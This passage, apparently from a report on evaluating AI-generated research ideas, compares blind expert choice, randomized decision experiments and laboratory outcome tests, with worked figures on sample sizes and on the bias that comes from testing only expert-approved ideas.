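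Each of these designs covers different steps between an original idea and a benefit.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind expert choice | Plausibility and relevance | Experts' time | Experts may prefer familiar ideas |
| Decisions with and without the ideas | Whether people act on them, and whether they choose better | Many people and many decisions | The decisions are usually artificial |
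| Later outcomes | Benefit | Years of waiting, or laboratory work | Usually only the chosen ideas get a test |

In a blind choice, experts see human and machine ideas without labels and pick the ones they would pursue. Scientists spent about 15 minutes each on the survey by Bao and colleagues, or roughly 1,700 hours in total. Even without labels, experts may still recognize a model's ideas by their style. *InsightPro* hid the names of the systems but did not rewrite the ideas in a common format. Rewriting would help hide the style and reduce elaboration bias, but it might remove useful detail.

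In the second design, researchers give a list of ideas to a random half of the decision-makers. The other half should get a list of the same length from another source, so that the comparison tests the ideas rather than the effect of having a list. Asking everyone for their decision before and after they read their list would show which ideas changed their decisions. To reliably detect a rise in correct choices from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,470 people per group if each person made one choice, and fewer if each person judged many cases.

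The second design also needs cases with a right answer that the model has not already learned, so the *Strategy Science* study excluded any start-up that GPT-4o recognised. Researchers can avoid this problem by using decisions whose outcomes are still unknown, but they then have to wait for the results.

Laboratory tests can show sooner whether an idea works. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a study in which GPT-4 proposed 12 drug combinations against breast cancer. In laboratory tests, three showed more synergy than combinations chosen as positive controls. Three of four further suggestions also showed some synergy. This is the most direct evidence here that a model's ideas can work, but 12 is a small number, and laboratory success does not establish that a combination would help patients. Without expert-proposed combinations for the same test, it is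 also unclear whether GPT-4 did better than experts would have.

Outside the laboratory, a council that acts on a warning never learns what would have happened without the warning. Researchers could offer the warning to a random half of a group of similar towns and compare ferry services between the two halves, but a study of rare hazards would require far more towns than exist.

Even when tests are quick, testing only the ideas that experts approve carries their biases into the results. Researchers can check for this by also testing a random sample of the rejected ideas. Suppose experts approve 20 ideas out of 100, and 6 of the 20 work. The researchers then test 20 of the 80 rejected ideas, which doubles the number of tests, and 3 of those work. The approved ideas succeed twice as often, so the experts' judgement is useful. But the 80 rejected ideas probably include about 12 that work, compared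 with 6 among the approved ideas.
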